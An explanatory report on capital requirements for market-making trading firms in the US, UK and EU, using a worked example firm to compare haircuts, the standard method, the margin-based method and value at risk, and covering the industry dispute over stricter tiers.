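# Capital and parent-support requirements for market-making firms, and whether similar rules could work for frontier AI developers

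## Why market makers must hold capital

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of loss-absorbing money that a supervisor requires a financial firm to hold. Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union set these requirements for banks and also for firms that trade securities on their own account. Many of these trading firms are market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell an instrument and earn the difference between the two prices. The requirement generally rises with the risk of the firm's positions, and if the firm belongs to a group, supervisors often expect the parent company to support it financially. A similar rule is one option for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. How far the comparison holds depends on what capital does in a trading firm and whom it protects.

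### How a market maker earns and loses money

A market-making firm might offer to buy a share at $49.99 and to sell it at $50.01. If it buys 10,000 shares from one investor and sells 10,000 to another a moment later, it keeps two cents a share, or $200. It repeats this all day in many instruments.

But buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment wanting the same quantity, so the market maker owns what it has bought until it can resell it. It also sells shares it does not own, by borrowing them, delivering them to the buyer, and later buying the same number to return to the lender. Traders call this selling short, and call the shares a firm owns its long positions. A market maker therefore nearly always holds positions whose price can move against it. If the share above falls by one dollar before the firm has resold its 10,000, the firm loses $10,000, which is what it earns from fifty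 round trips. Such losses are not only bad luck, because traders with fresh news trade first against out-of-date quotes. As a result, a market maker tends to buy just before prices fall and sell just before they rise.

Hedging removes much of the risk. A firm that has bought shares in one oil company can short another's, so a general fall in oil shares costs it little. But the two share prices can still diverge, and on a large book of positions that can cost a great deal. Jane Street, one of the largest trading firms, lost about $15 billion in July 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. That is nearly as much as its trading revenue for the whole first quarter, which was a record $16.1 billion according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*.

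A market maker can lose heavily without a large move in prices if its own systems fail. In *Frenemies at the gates*, a speech from the Bank of England's supervisory side, Jackson (2026) gives the example of Knight Capital, an American electronic market maker. In 2012, the firm's new trading code sent a stream of mistaken orders to the New York Stock Exchange, and the firm reportedly lost almost $500m in one morning. Jackson attributes the loss to a simple version-control error.

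### Capital, liquidity, margin and leverage

News reports often use these four words interchangeably, but they mean different things. An invented trading firm, Firm M, helps show the differences. It has equity of $1,000m and a subordinated loan of $300m from its parent company, meaning that the loan ranks behind the firm's ordinary debts if the firm fails. It holds $4,000m of listed shares long and has sold $3,600m of other shares short. Its fixed costs, such as salaries, rent and data lines, are $400m a year.

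| What Firm M has | $m | How it paid for it | $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares held long | 4,000 | Shares sold short, which it must buy back | 3,600 |
| Cash, including collateral posted | 900 | Subordinated loan from parent | 300 |
| | | Equity | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | Total | 4,900 |

The $900m of cash follows from the other figures if the firm has no other assets or debts. A real firm would leave most of its short-sale proceeds with the share lenders and borrow from a bank against its long positions. This would add entries to both columns but leave the equity unchanged.

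Capital is the money that absorbs losses before ordinary creditors lose anything. Firm M's capital, shown in the right-hand column, is $1,300m, including the parent's loan. Holding capital means funding the business partly with money that nobody can demand back when things go badly. The firm can still spend that money, and Firm M has spent most of its capital on shares.

If every share price falls by 10%, Firm M loses $400m on its long positions and gains $360m on its short ones, a net loss of $40m. If instead the shares it owns fall by 10% and the shares it has sold short rise by 5%, it loses $400m on the long positions and $180m on the short ones. The total loss of $580m is more than half its equity, even though neither price move is unusual on its own.

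Liquidity is the ability to make payments on the day they fall due, and it depends on the assets in the left-hand column. Firm M could have all its equity intact and still fail if it had to pay out $1,000m this afternoon and could not sell the shares it holds fast enough to raise the rest of the cash.

Margin is collateral that a trader posts with a bank or clearing house against possible losses on open positions. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that trades complete. Posted margin still belongs to Firm M, so posting it uses up cash but does not reduce the firm's capital. When prices move against the firm, the clearing house calls for more margin, often within the day, and the firm must find the cash even though it has not yet closed the position. In July 2026 such calls drove the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell a large part of its share portfolio to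 Citadel, Bloomberg reported. Margin protects only the party that holds it, while capital protects all the firm's creditors.

Leverage is the ratio of a firm's total positions to its capital. Firm M's long and short positions add up to $7,600m, or 7.6 times its equity. The ratio would be the same if the firm held short-dated government bonds instead of shares, although the likely losses would be far smaller. A limit on leverage is therefore crude, but it is also hard to game because applying it doesn't require anyone to estimate risk.

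*A Comparison and Analysis of Prudential Standards in the Securities Sector* (2015), by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, contrasts two approaches to capital rules. The European approach, taken from bank regulation, concentrates on solvency, meaning whether the firm has enough capital for the risks on its balance sheet. The American net capital rule concentrates on liquid assets. It starts from a similar sum of equity and subordinated debt, subtracts assets the firm could not sell quickly, such as real estate and unsecured loans, and then takes a fixed percentage, called a haircut, off the value of the firm's securities to allow for a fall in price. If Firm M spent $100m of its cash on an office building, its capital would stay the same under the European approach, but its net capital under the American rule would drop by $100m. IOSCO nonetheless found that both approaches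 are meant to protect customers and creditors from losses and delays if the firm fails.

### What counts as capital

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises most of the country's trading firms, and its rules defining capital have been in force since 1 April 2026. The FCA's policy statement on those rules (FCA, 2025) sorts capital into tiers by how well it absorbs losses. The top tier consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Shares count only once the firm has irrevocably received the money, even though company law may accept an investor's promise to pay. The firm cannot lend an investor the money to buy its shares, except in the ordinary course of business, and it generally needs the FCA's permission to return capital. Profits from the current year count once an independent auditor has verified them and the firm has deducted expected dividends and taxes.

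The middle tier consists of instruments that convert into shares, or lose their value, when the firm's top-tier capital falls to a set level. The bottom tier consists of subordinated loans. To qualify, a loan must rank behind ordinary creditors, carry no security or guarantee that improves the lender's ranking, and have an original term of at least five years. The amount that counts as capital falls daily over the loan's last five years. With three years left, the $300m from Firm M's parent would count as $180m.

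The firm then deducts from the top tier its losses for the current year, intangible assets, tax credits that depend on future profits, pension fund surpluses, holdings of its own shares, and most long-term stakes in other financial firms. The FCA explains that accounting values can be uncertain, can vanish under stress, or can depend on the firm staying in business. For example, a trading firm's code may be its most valuable asset but sell for little in a liquidation. The firm also deducts a flat 0.1% of its trading book, counting both long and short positions, to allow for uncertainty in how it has valued them. For Firm M that is $7.6m, which is small enough to ignore. Finally, the firm removes any profit its accounts record when its own credit worsens and the market value of its debts falls.

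UK rules restrict the mix of capital as well as the total. The top tier must cover at least 56% of the requirement, and the top two tiers together at least 75%, so loans can meet at most a quarter of it. Before any losses, Firm M has $1,000m of equity and a $300m loan. It could meet a requirement of $1,300m, because its equity exceeds the $975m that the top two tiers must cover. After a $400m loss, its equity and loan still total $900m, but its remaining $600m of equity can support a requirement of only $800m. US rules are looser. IOSCO recorded a minimum term of one year for subordinated loans to US broker-dealers, and a limit on such debt of 70% of total debt and equity.

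### Surviving losses and paying for a wind-down

Supervisors want capital for two purposes. The first is to let a firm lose money and keep trading. After the bad day described above, Firm M would have $420m of equity left and could open the next morning. Part of this protection comes from capital above the minimum. Under the American rule, as reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 15c3-1 and Related Interpretations* (2025), a firm must have its minimum net capital "at all times", so it cannot use up that minimum and keep trading as before. A prudent firm therefore keeps a surplus to cover losses on ordinary bad days. The minimum should still be there when the surplus has gone and the supervisor steps in.

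The second purpose of capital is to pay for winding down, or closing, the firm. A firm that has stopped trading has no trading income, but it still needs staff to sell its positions, settle its trades and return what it has borrowed. UK and EU rules set a separate floor for this, the fixed overheads requirement, equal to a quarter of a year's fixed costs. Firm M's fixed costs are about $33m a month, so its floor is $100m, enough to cover three months. The FCA (2025), in an engagement paper on market risk (the risk of loss from adverse price moves), says it does not run a "zero failure" regime. It expects some trading firms to fail and wants them to do so in an orderly way.

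The parent's loan to Firm M serves mainly the second purpose. If the firm lost $1,100m, its debts would exceed its assets, and the loan would not keep it open. The banks and clearing houses could still recover everything they were owed, because the parent is repaid only after them and would bear the last $100m of the loss.

Capital also gives owners a reason to care how the firm manages risk, because they have a good deal of their own money in it. But capital would not have stopped Knight's faulty code. The FCA cites the international standard-setters as saying that firms need both capital and good controls, since neither can replace the other.

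### Why supervise a firm that has no depositors

Bank regulation exists largely to protect depositors. Trading firms have no depositors, and some have no outside customers. It is not obvious why a supervisor should object if the owners of Firm M gamble with their own $1,000m.

The owners can lose only what they have put in. Suppose Firm M lost $1,500m, perhaps because a software fault built up unintended positions. The owners would lose $1,000m, the parent would lose its $300m, and those the firm owed would bear the remaining $200m.

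When a market maker fails, a bank is often exposed to the losses. Jackson describes trading firms as both rivals and clients of the banks, which lend to them, give them access to markets and clear their trades. The clearing house guarantees each trade to both sides, and a bank that is a member of the clearing house guarantees the trading firm's obligations to it. If the firm cannot pay, the bank must settle its trades, unwind its positions at whatever price the market offers, and try to recover the difference from the firm. Regulators pushed banks out of trading for their own profit after the 2008 crisis, but Jackson argues that some of the risk has returned to them because their trading clients can default.

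Speed makes the risk worse because a firm connected directly to an exchange can trade in microseconds, bypassing the order limits in its bank's systems. The bank may need seconds or tens of seconds to add up the firm's positions, and minutes to get a person to act. Jackson rates a runaway algorithm as unlikely but potentially very costly, which seems fair given one well-known case.

Losses can also spread through prices. A failing firm quickly sells what it owns and buys back what it has sold short, which moves prices against everyone with similar positions. It also stops quoting prices, which makes it harder for other investors to trade when they most want to.

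Trading firms reply that these arguments justify requiring some capital, but not as much as a bank needs. EPTA (2026), the association of European principal trading firms, points out that its members take no deposits, trade only with their own capital and have no public backstop. The FCA accepts much of this case, noting that the firms it supervises are generally smaller than banks, that they should usually be able to sell their positions quickly, and that competitors should in time take over the business of one that fails. But while listed shares are easy to sell on an ordinary day, a trading firm is most likely to fail on a day when others are selling too. The claim that firms trade only with their own capital also holds only until that capital runs out. Neither point shows that a trading firm needs as much capital as a bank with the same positions, though the FCA acknowledges that requiring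 less could lead to more failures.

### From the net capital rule to rules for investment firms

The modern US rule dates from the SEC's *Adoption of Uniform Net Capital Rule and an Alternative Net Capital Requirement* (1975), which took effect for brokers and dealers on 1 September of that year. Europe followed in 1993 with one directive that introduced the authorisation of investment firms and another, the Capital Adequacy Directive, that introduced capital requirements for market risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, issued its own market-risk rules in 1996 and rewrote them after the 2008 crisis. According to the FCA, UK trading firms have used essentially the Basel method throughout, although the Committee designed it for banks. Lawmakers first wrote separate regimes for investment firms with the EU's Investment Firms Regulation, in force from June 2021,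 and the UK's Investment Firms Prudential Regime, in force from January 2022. The UK has since given these firms their own definition of capital, and a further instrument on that definition, listed in the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026), takes effect on 31 July 2026.

The separation from bank rules is still incomplete. For market risk, the UK regime still uses the bank rules as they stood on 31 December 2021. In the EU, Wilkes (2024) reported in *Prop shops recoil from EU’s ‘ill-fitting’ capital regime* that large trading firms were complaining about rules inherited from the banks. There is a reasonable argument for using bank rules, because a given position carries the same price risk whoever holds it. The argument against is that the harm caused by a failure differs a good deal between a bank and a trading firm. In December 2025 the FCA opened a review of its market-risk requirements,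 setting out seven possible methods without stating a preference, and said that it saw no evidence for raising the minimum.

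## Deciding which trading firms the rules cover and how strictly

Capital rules apply to legal entities. A trading group may own a dozen companies, each in a different country, and a supervisor can demand capital only from those under its legal authority. Before measuring any company's risk, the supervisor has to decide which companies to cover and which of those to treat like banks.

The choice matters more than it did twenty years ago. As banks withdrew from trading for their own profit after the 2008 crisis, non-bank trading firms took over much of the quoting of prices. The largest now earn as much from trading as the major global investment banks, according to Jackson. They have largely displaced banks as the main market makers on exchanges in shares and in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade like a company's. They also compete with banks in currencies and corporate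 debt. Several now hold positions overnight or longer, as hedge funds do, and borrow from banks to pay for them.

### Who falls under the rules in the UK, the EU and the US

The UK and the EU used to exempt some trading firms, known as "local" firms, from market-risk requirements. The UK dropped the exemption when its new regime began in 2022. The FCA explains that these firms had become more sophisticated and significant, and some were trading globally. Its market-risk requirements now apply to the firms it supervises that deal in financial instruments on their own account and run a trading book. A start-up with a handful of traders uses the same formulas as Firm M, though its smaller positions produce a smaller requirement.

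The tier above this one consists of investment firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has designated for its own supervision. These firms follow the bank rules. According to AFME (2026), the association of Europe's large banks, the PRA uses a firm's total assets, including those of its subsidiaries, as the reference point for designation.

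In the EU, the Investment Firms Regulation and the related directives set the following size tiers for firms, other than commodity dealers, that trade on their own account or underwrite securities. Each figure is an average over twelve months.

| Total assets, including subsidiaries | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below €5bn | Rules for investment firms |
| €5bn to €15bn | Rules for investment firms, unless the national supervisor decides that the firm is important enough to follow bank rules |
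| €15bn to €30bn | Bank capital rules, but with an investment firm's licence |
| €30bn or more | Generally a bank licence as well as bank capital rules |

In the US, coverage depends mainly on what a firm does. A firm in the business of dealing in securities must register with the SEC, and registration brings it under the net capital rule. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 excludes what lawyers call traders, who buy and sell for their own account but not "as a part of a regular business". A market maker in shares usually registers anyway, because stock exchanges admit only registered firms as members. A firm can trade US government bonds on a large scale without joining an exchange, and some active trading firms in that market never registered. Dealers in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on a price or an interest rate, register separately and have their own capital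 rules. In 2018 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fixed its main threshold for registration at $8bn of swaps by face value over twelve months.

In February 2024 the SEC tried to bring the unregistered firms under its rules by defining "regular business". Its rule covered anyone who regularly offered to buy and sell the same security at or near the best available prices. It also covered anyone who earned revenue mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices, or from the payments that trading venues make to attract quotes. Groups representing private funds and crypto firms sued. In November 2024 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the SEC had exceeded its powers by removing the distinction between dealers and traders. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025, so the old boundary stands. Any boundary that depends on describing an activity is open to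 this kind of challenge. The EU's size thresholds are harder to dispute, although a firm's size is a poor guide to its risk.

### Positions held outside the covered company

Suppose Firm M's parent owns a second company in a country that sets no capital requirement for firms trading their own money. Each evening Firm M transfers $3,000m of its long positions and $2,700m of its short positions to this affiliate. Firm M's own positions fall from $7,600m to $1,900m, and its market-risk requirement falls by roughly three-quarters. The group can still lose as much as before. If Firm M has guaranteed the affiliate's debts, it will have to pay them when a large loss leaves the affiliate unable to.

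Jackson warns that trading groups may hold risk positions through unregulated companies and that they publish very little about themselves. They have no outside investors, so they do not produce the monthly valuations and investor letters that hedge funds do. AFME adds that UK supervision stops at the registered firm and that no single supervisor sees the whole of such a group. Neither estimates how much risk the uncovered companies hold. The EU's €15bn test also leaves out the assets of non-EU subsidiaries that trade on their own account. One remedy is to supervise the group as a whole. Where that is impossible, AFME suggests multiplying the local company's requirement to allow for risks elsewhere in the group.

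Strict rules can push firms to move positions beyond the rules' reach. EPTA, the trading firms' association, reports that some firms have given up their European licences and moved capital to operations outside the UK and the EU. It gives no numbers, and its members would benefit if supervisors believed it. But the example of Firm M shows that firms do have an incentive to move positions this way.

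### The dispute over strictness

The FCA's suggestion that trading firms might need lighter rules than banks drew replies from the two associations a day apart in February 2026.

EPTA wants capital requirements to be no higher than an orderly wind-down needs. Since its members have no public backstop, it thinks the supervisor only needs to make sure that a failing firm can close without leaving others unpaid. It suggests, for example, cutting the basic charges on shares from 8% to 4% of the position. It would apply such cuts to every investment firm rather than give certain types a discount.

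EPTA's ceiling would depend on how much a firm lost during the wind-down. Firm M's fixed costs for three months come to $100m, but the FCA points out that a firm may also lose money while it sells its positions. If the bad day described earlier occurred during the wind-down, Firm M would lose another $580m and need $680m in total, more than half its present capital. EPTA does not specify how bad a market the calculation should assume, so its standard could be lenient or strict.

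AFME would divide firms into two tiers. Most would keep simple rules, and could stay on the current method if they preferred. The upper tier would consist of firms "material to price formation in one or more asset classes", which AFME calls systemic non-bank liquidity providers. A firm would enter it by meeting at least one of five tests in any asset class:

- a sustained leading share of trading volume or of quoted prices
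- an unusually large contribution to the orders waiting on exchanges
- a demonstrable influence on price levels, volatility or the gap between buying and selling prices
- extensive links to clearing houses and to the banks that finance its positions
- the capacity to build up positions within the day through automated trading

AFME attaches no numbers to these tests, and the last would cover almost any electronic market maker, however small. This seems to conflict with its assurance that the vast majority of firms would stay in the simpler tier. AFME also suggests a scoring system like the one supervisors use to identify banks important to a national economy. That would work better, because a firm would have to rank high on several measures, not just speed, to enter the upper tier.

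Firms in the upper tier would have to use the new bank method for measuring market risk. The PRA plans to bring those rules into force for banks in January 2027, except the rules on internal models, which follow a year later. The upper-tier firms would remain under the FCA, but AFME also wants them to face supervision of the whole group, monitoring during the trading day, and an analysis of how they would cope with a cash shortage or a failure.

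Global Trading's *AFME says systemic prop firms need bank-like capital rules* points out that both sides have money at stake. A lower requirement would let EPTA's members trade more on the same capital or return some of it to their owners. AFME's members already meet bank-level requirements and would gain if their competitors had to do the same. But banks would also bear some of the losses if a trading firm failed. They share that concern with the supervisor, so AFME's warnings are more than a complaint about competition. AFME also asks the FCA to consider FCA-supervised companies that belong to foreign banking groups separately, a request that could benefit some of its members.

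The two submissions are closer than they first appear, because AFME accepts lighter rules for small firms and much of EPTA's argument is explicitly about "non-systemic" firms. EPTA describes its members as Europe's leading trading firms but never discusses whether any of them is systemic. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether any trading firms are systemic and, if so, how a supervisor should identify them.

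### Whether the same position carries the same risk

AFME's case for bank-like rules rests partly on the principle that a position carries the same price risk whoever holds it. That is a good reason to measure the risk in the same way for banks and trading firms, but they may still need different amounts of capital, because the supervisor must also decide how rare a failure should be. Suppose a portfolio loses more than $10m on one day in a hundred, and more than $16m on one day in a thousand. A supervisor protecting depositors might require $16m of capital, while one that can tolerate an occasional failure might require $10m, even though both accept the same estimates of the risk.

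Who holds a position can also affect the eventual loss. A bank with stable deposits and access to central-bank loans can often wait for prices to recover. A trading firm that borrows against its positions may have to sell as soon as its lenders ask for more collateral, turning a temporary fall into a permanent loss. EPTA cites the lack of a public backstop in its members' favour, but that lack also makes them more likely to sell in a crisis. However, a market maker that resells its shares within minutes has much less time to lose money than a bank that holds bonds for weeks. The principle is sound for price risk on a given day, but differences in funding and holding time can make a trading firm safer or riskier than a bank with the same positions.

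### Whether rivals would replace a failed market maker

AFME disputes the FCA's expectation that competitors would in time take over a failed firm's business. It says supervisors cannot assume this where one firm dominates a market, and gives UK ETFs as an example. Rivals have their own risk limits, and they may hold similar positions that are losing money at the same time. Their lenders may also be demanding more collateral. Both claims can be true, because the FCA is describing the months after a failure and AFME is describing the same day.

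Knight Capital's near-failure in 2012 offers some support for the FCA. Brokers redirected orders to other market makers within hours, and outside investors rescued the firm the following week. But only Knight was in trouble, and its rivals had spare capital. AFME's example of a shock that hits every firm is early 2021, when small investors rushed to buy shares in the video-game retailer GameStop. AFME says a large proportion of the market makers serving retail brokers cut back or stopped trading because they lacked the capital or the systems to cope. It cites no source for this, and no major market maker failed in the episode. Jane Street's $15 billion loss in July 2026 is also inconclusive, because the firm kept trading and so nobody had to replace it.

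AFME notes that the largest trading firms have expanded into UK government bonds in recent years and that none has yet been through a market-wide crisis in these bonds, so it is also unclear how they would cope with one.

Higher capital requirements make the first failure less likely, but they may also make it harder for the surviving firms to replace the failed one, because those firms can take on new business only with capital above their own minimum. EPTA argues that requirements that jump in volatile markets leave firms with less room to trade when investors most need them. A stricter tier therefore makes most sense for a firm so dominant in one market that its rivals could not replace it the same day. Neither association publishes the market shares that would help show whether any UK firm is that dominant.

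### Thresholds and cliff edges

Size is the easiest basis for a tier, but total assets can be a very poor guide to how much a firm could lose. A firm with $24bn of government bonds due in three months would fall under the EU's bank rules, although a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost it only about $60m. Firm M, with assets of $4.9bn, would be in the lowest EU tier, even though it lost $580m on its bad day.

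One association, EPTA, says that the measure exaggerates the risk of market makers, because accounting standards often prevent them from netting offsetting positions. It suggests using net assets instead. The other, AFME, says that size alone does not show how hard a firm would be to replace or how closely it is tied to others. The measure can also miss a firm that builds large positions during the day and closes them by evening, because its balance sheet at the close may look small.

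With any threshold, a small change in a firm's size or market share can bring a large change in its obligations. A firm just below the threshold has a reason to turn business away. It may do so in a crisis, when heavy trading swells its balance sheet and other investors most need someone to trade with. A firm that crosses the threshold by accident may suddenly need more capital and new systems.

AFME proposes basing some of its tests on moving averages, which the EU thresholds already use. If a firm's assets rise from €12bn to €18bn for one month, its twelve-month average rises only to €12.5bn, which is below the €15bn threshold. If its assets stay at €18bn, the average reaches the threshold after six months, so the firm has time to prepare. In October 2026, the FCA proposed a longer period for a different set of rules, which make named senior managers personally accountable. Travers Smith's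 *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) reports that the stricter version would apply to wholesale firms with assets of £750m, averaged over three years. With a three-year average, the firm in the example would take eighteen months to reach €15bn.

A longer averaging period keeps a fast-growing firm under rules meant for a smaller one for longer. A firm that has shrunk also has to wait before it can leave the stricter tier. Obligations still jump when the average crosses the threshold. Akin's *EU/UK Regulatory Round-Up* (2026) describes two other remedies in the FCA's July 2026 proposals for fund managers. The FCA would use three tiers, so that obligations grow in stages, and would give firms six months after crossing a reporting threshold before the heavier reporting begins.

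It would make sense to assign trading firms to tiers using an average over past months. A firm's importance to a market usually changes over months or years, so an average captures it reasonably well. The amount of capital would be better set with a measure that updates quickly, because a firm's positions can multiply within minutes and an average of past months is a poor guide to what it could lose today.

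The FCA has not yet said which approach it prefers. In *Renaissance at market speed*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, acknowledged the conflicting arguments from trading firms and large brokers and promised to follow the evidence. The FCA said it aimed to publish a consultation paper in 2026. Proskauer's *FinReg Monthly Update* (2026) lists no such paper among its UK highlights for October, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The existing rules will apply until the FCA makes new ones.

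## Turning trading positions into a capital requirement

Once a supervisor decides that its rules cover Firm M, it must calculate how much capital the firm has to hold. The FCA explains that regulators can either estimate possible losses themselves and write percentages into the rules, or rely on a model run by the firm or its clearing house. For Firm M, which holds $4,000m of shares long and has sold $3,600m short, the four main methods in the current rules require between $390m and $990m of capital.

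### US haircuts

The American net capital rule starts from the firm's capital and subtracts a haircut for each type of security. For most listed shares, the rule text reproduced by FINRA sets the haircut at 15% of the larger side of the book, plus 15% of whatever part of the smaller side exceeds a quarter of the larger. For Firm M:

- larger side: 15% × $4,000m = $600m
- smaller side above a quarter of the larger: 15% × ($3,600m − $1,000m) = $390m
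- total haircut: $990m

Firm M's capital of $1,300m therefore shrinks to net capital of $310m, which must meet a minimum. For a firm in general securities business, the Federal Register (1997) gives the basic minimum as the greater of $250,000 or one-fifteenth of the firm's liabilities, with some exclusions. Even if all $3,600m that Firm M owes on its short sales counted as liabilities, the minimum would be $240m, so Firm M would exceed it by at least $70m.

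Haircuts on bonds rise with the time to maturity, because the price of a long-dated bond moves more when interest rates change. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists haircuts on US government bonds from zero for those due within three months to 6% for those due in 25 years or more. Haircuts on corporate bonds with little credit risk range from 2% to 9%. Hedging a bond can reduce its haircut substantially. A seven-year corporate bond normally carries a 7% haircut, but only 2.5% if the firm has shorted a government bond of nearly the same maturity. A firm gets no such reduction for hedging one company's shares with another's, however closely their prices move together.

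The rule also requires more capital for positions that would be hard to sell. Shares that trade off-exchange, with only one or two other market makers quoting prices, carry a 40% haircut. If a stake in one company exceeds 10% of the firm's capital before haircuts, the excess carries an extra 15% haircut. Firm M's threshold would be $130m, so a $330m stake would add $30m to its haircuts.

The accuracy of a fixed percentage depends on the judgement used to set it. In February 2026, SEC staff set a 2% haircut for payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. Dechert's *SEC Staff Publishes 2% Net Capital Haircut Requirement for Payment Stablecoins* notes that some brokers had previously applied 100% as a precaution. Before the change, two brokers with identical holdings could therefore have reported very different net capital.

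Some large US brokers have permission to use their own models instead of these haircuts. The SEC (2019) raised the minimum capital for those firms but put off a proposed test of whether they would have enough cash in a crisis.

### The standard method in the UK and the EU

The standard method for shares has two charges. One covers specific risk, the chance that a company's share price moves differently from the market. It is 8% of the firm's gross position, which is the long and short positions added together. The other covers general risk, the chance that the whole market moves, and is 8% of the difference between the long and short positions. If all of Firm M's shares belong to one national market, the calculation is:

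- specific risk: 8% × ($4,000m + $3,600m) = $608m
- general risk: 8% × ($4,000m − $3,600m) = $32m
- total: $640m

Hedging within a single market does not reduce the requirement. As the smaller side grows toward the size of the larger, the second charge falls but the first rises by the same amount. The total therefore always equals 16% of the larger side, and Firm M would need $640m even if it had no short positions. Hedging across two markets increases the requirement, because the rules calculate the net position in each market separately. If Firm M held only American shares long and only British shares short, it would need $1,216m.

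For shares, EPTA's proposal to cut both charges to 4% would halve the requirement to $320m without changing how the formula treats hedges. EPTA complains most about the treatment of bonds. The method sorts bonds into three zones, roughly those due within one year, in one to four years, and after four years. It weights each position by maturity and then charges a percentage of the long and short positions that offset each other. The charge is 40% for offsets between neighbouring zones and 150% for offsets between the shortest and longest zones.

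Suppose a firm hedges a five-year bond by shorting one due in thirteen months, and the offsetting amount after weighting is $10m. The charge is $4m. Five weeks later the shorter bond has moved into the first maturity zone, and the charge rises to $15m although the risk has hardly changed. EPTA says such rules can mean a firm has to take more risk to reduce its requirement. The FCA has also seen examples from trading firms, especially in short-dated contracts, where the standard figure was far above both the margin on the same positions and the usual model estimates.

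### Using the clearing house's margin

With the FCA's permission, a firm can base its requirement on the margin it posts for cleared positions. It takes the third-highest daily total from the previous three months and multiplies it by 1.3. If Firm M's third-highest total is $300m, its requirement is $390m.

This saves the firm from building its own model. Clearing houses and the banks that clear trades have good reason to make their margin models cautious, because they lose money if a client defaults and the margin is too small. They also have their own supervisors. The FCA still attaches conditions, because a firm that uses this method is in effect outsourcing its capital calculation.

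Because the method uses the third-highest day, two exceptional days have no effect, but a third can raise the requirement for months. Suppose Firm M normally posts $150m in margin, which gives a requirement of $195m. If a crisis doubles its margin for three days, the requirement also doubles, to $390m, until those days drop out of the three-month window. To avoid such jumps, EPTA wants to drop the multiplier and use an average. With three days at $300m and 57 at $150m, the average would be about $158m. The requirement would be steadier, but on the worst days it would be little more than half the margin the clearing house required.

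EPTA also says that the present method overstates actual losses by between five and almost a hundred times. It has offered the supporting data to the FCA but did not publish it with its response. The comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems, because capital is meant to cover losses much larger than the usual ones. If Firm M's profit typically varies by $10m a day, $390m is 39 times that amount. That is still well below the $580m the firm lost on its bad day.

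The method covers only positions that go through a clearing house or that a clearing member takes responsibility for settling. A firm must use the standard method for the rest. Even for cleared positions, there is no set way to recognise a hedge if it holds the long side at one clearer and the short side at another.

### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The model method in the current UK rules uses a probability of 1% and a period of ten trading days. A firm can estimate value at risk by applying past price moves to its current positions, or by assuming that profits follow a bell curve, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

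Suppose Firm M's daily profit has a standard deviation of $10m, so it typically varies by about that much around its average. If daily profits follow a bell curve, the firm loses more than 2.33 standard deviations, or $23.3m, on one day in a hundred. To convert this to a ten-day figure, the firm multiplies by the square root of ten, about 3.16, rather than by ten, because good and bad days partly cancel out. The ten-day value at risk is therefore about $74m.

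The firm then repeats the calculation using price moves from a period of severe stress. If the standard deviation in that period is $20m, the stressed value at risk is $147m. The rules add the two figures together after multiplying each by at least three:

3 × $74m + 3 × $147m ≈ $660m

The multiplier can rise to four if the model performs badly, which would bring the total to about $880m. EPTA considers it excessive to add the two figures, since both describe the same portfolio and already use a ten-day period. The objection has some merit, and the Basel Committee has replaced the sum with a single stressed measure in its newer rules for banks. But the multiplier also allows for errors in the model, and a firm may not know how large those errors are until they have led to losses.

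The method has had no effect on FCA-supervised trading firms so far, because none has permission to use it. Firms told the FCA that the standards for approving and maintaining a model were too burdensome. Those standards were designed for large international banks, which can save enough capital to justify the cost. On the figures above, Firm M would need $20m more capital with a model than under the standard method.

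### Why the answers differ

The methods differ most in how they treat hedges. The table compares Firm M with a version of itself that holds the same $4,000m of shares but has sold nothing short. The model-method figures for the unhedged portfolio use an assumed daily variation of 1% of its value, or 2% under stress.

| Method | Firm M | Without short positions |
|---|---|---|
| US haircuts | $990m | $600m |
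| UK and EU standard method | $640m | $640m |
| Clearing margin × 1.3 | $390m | Depends on the clearing house's model |
| Value at risk, normal plus stressed | $660m | $2,650m |

If all shares fell by 10%, Firm M would lose $40m and the unhedged firm would lose $400m. Only the model method clearly reflects this difference. Under the US formula, Firm M could cut its haircut from $990m to $600m by buying back $2,600m of its short positions, but its loss from the same 10% fall would rise from $40m to $300m.

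The fixed formulas look better on a day when hedges fail. On Firm M's bad day, the short positions added to the loss instead of reducing it. The total loss of $580m is 58 times the standard deviation in the model, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. The model method covers the loss only because of the multiplier and the stressed figure. A charge on gross positions is a crude way to allow for such days, but it doesn't depend on past price relationships continuing.

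Hedges are most likely to fail when many firms hold the same positions. In August 2007, several funds with similar computer-driven share portfolios lost heavily within days as some of them sold, although the broad market hardly moved. None of the four methods accounts for how much of a position other firms hold. Stressed value at risk reflects this risk only if the chosen period contains such an episode. Margin may rise as the trade unwinds, but by then the firm is already losing money.

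The methods also account only roughly for how long a position takes to sell. The standard UK and EU charge is the same for a share that changes hands every second as for one that trades a few times a day. The US rule raises the haircut for some thinly traded shares, while the model method assumes ten days for every position.

### From position risk to the full requirement

In the UK and the EU, the charge for positions is only one part of the calculation. A trading firm's requirement is the highest of three amounts:

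- a fixed minimum, which for a firm dealing on its own account is £750,000 in the UK and €750,000 in the EU
- a quarter of its annual fixed costs, which for Firm M is $100m
- the sum of its risk factors, which the rules call K-factors

Some of the risk factors apply to client business, such as holding clients' money, and are zero for a firm without clients. For Firm M, suppose that it trades $20,000m of shares a day and would lose $100m if the banks it has uncleared contracts with defaulted. Its risk factors are then:

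| Risk factor | Calculation | $m |
|---|---|---|
| Net position risk | Standard method | 640 |
| Daily trading volume | 0.1% of $20,000m | 20 |
| Counterparty default | 1.6% of $100m, multiplied by 1.2 and by 1.5 | 3 |
| Concentration | No exposure above a quarter of capital | 0 |
| Total | | 663 |

The requirement is $663m, because the sum of the risk factors is much higher than the other two amounts. If the FCA allowed the firm to use the margin method instead, the requirement would be $413m.

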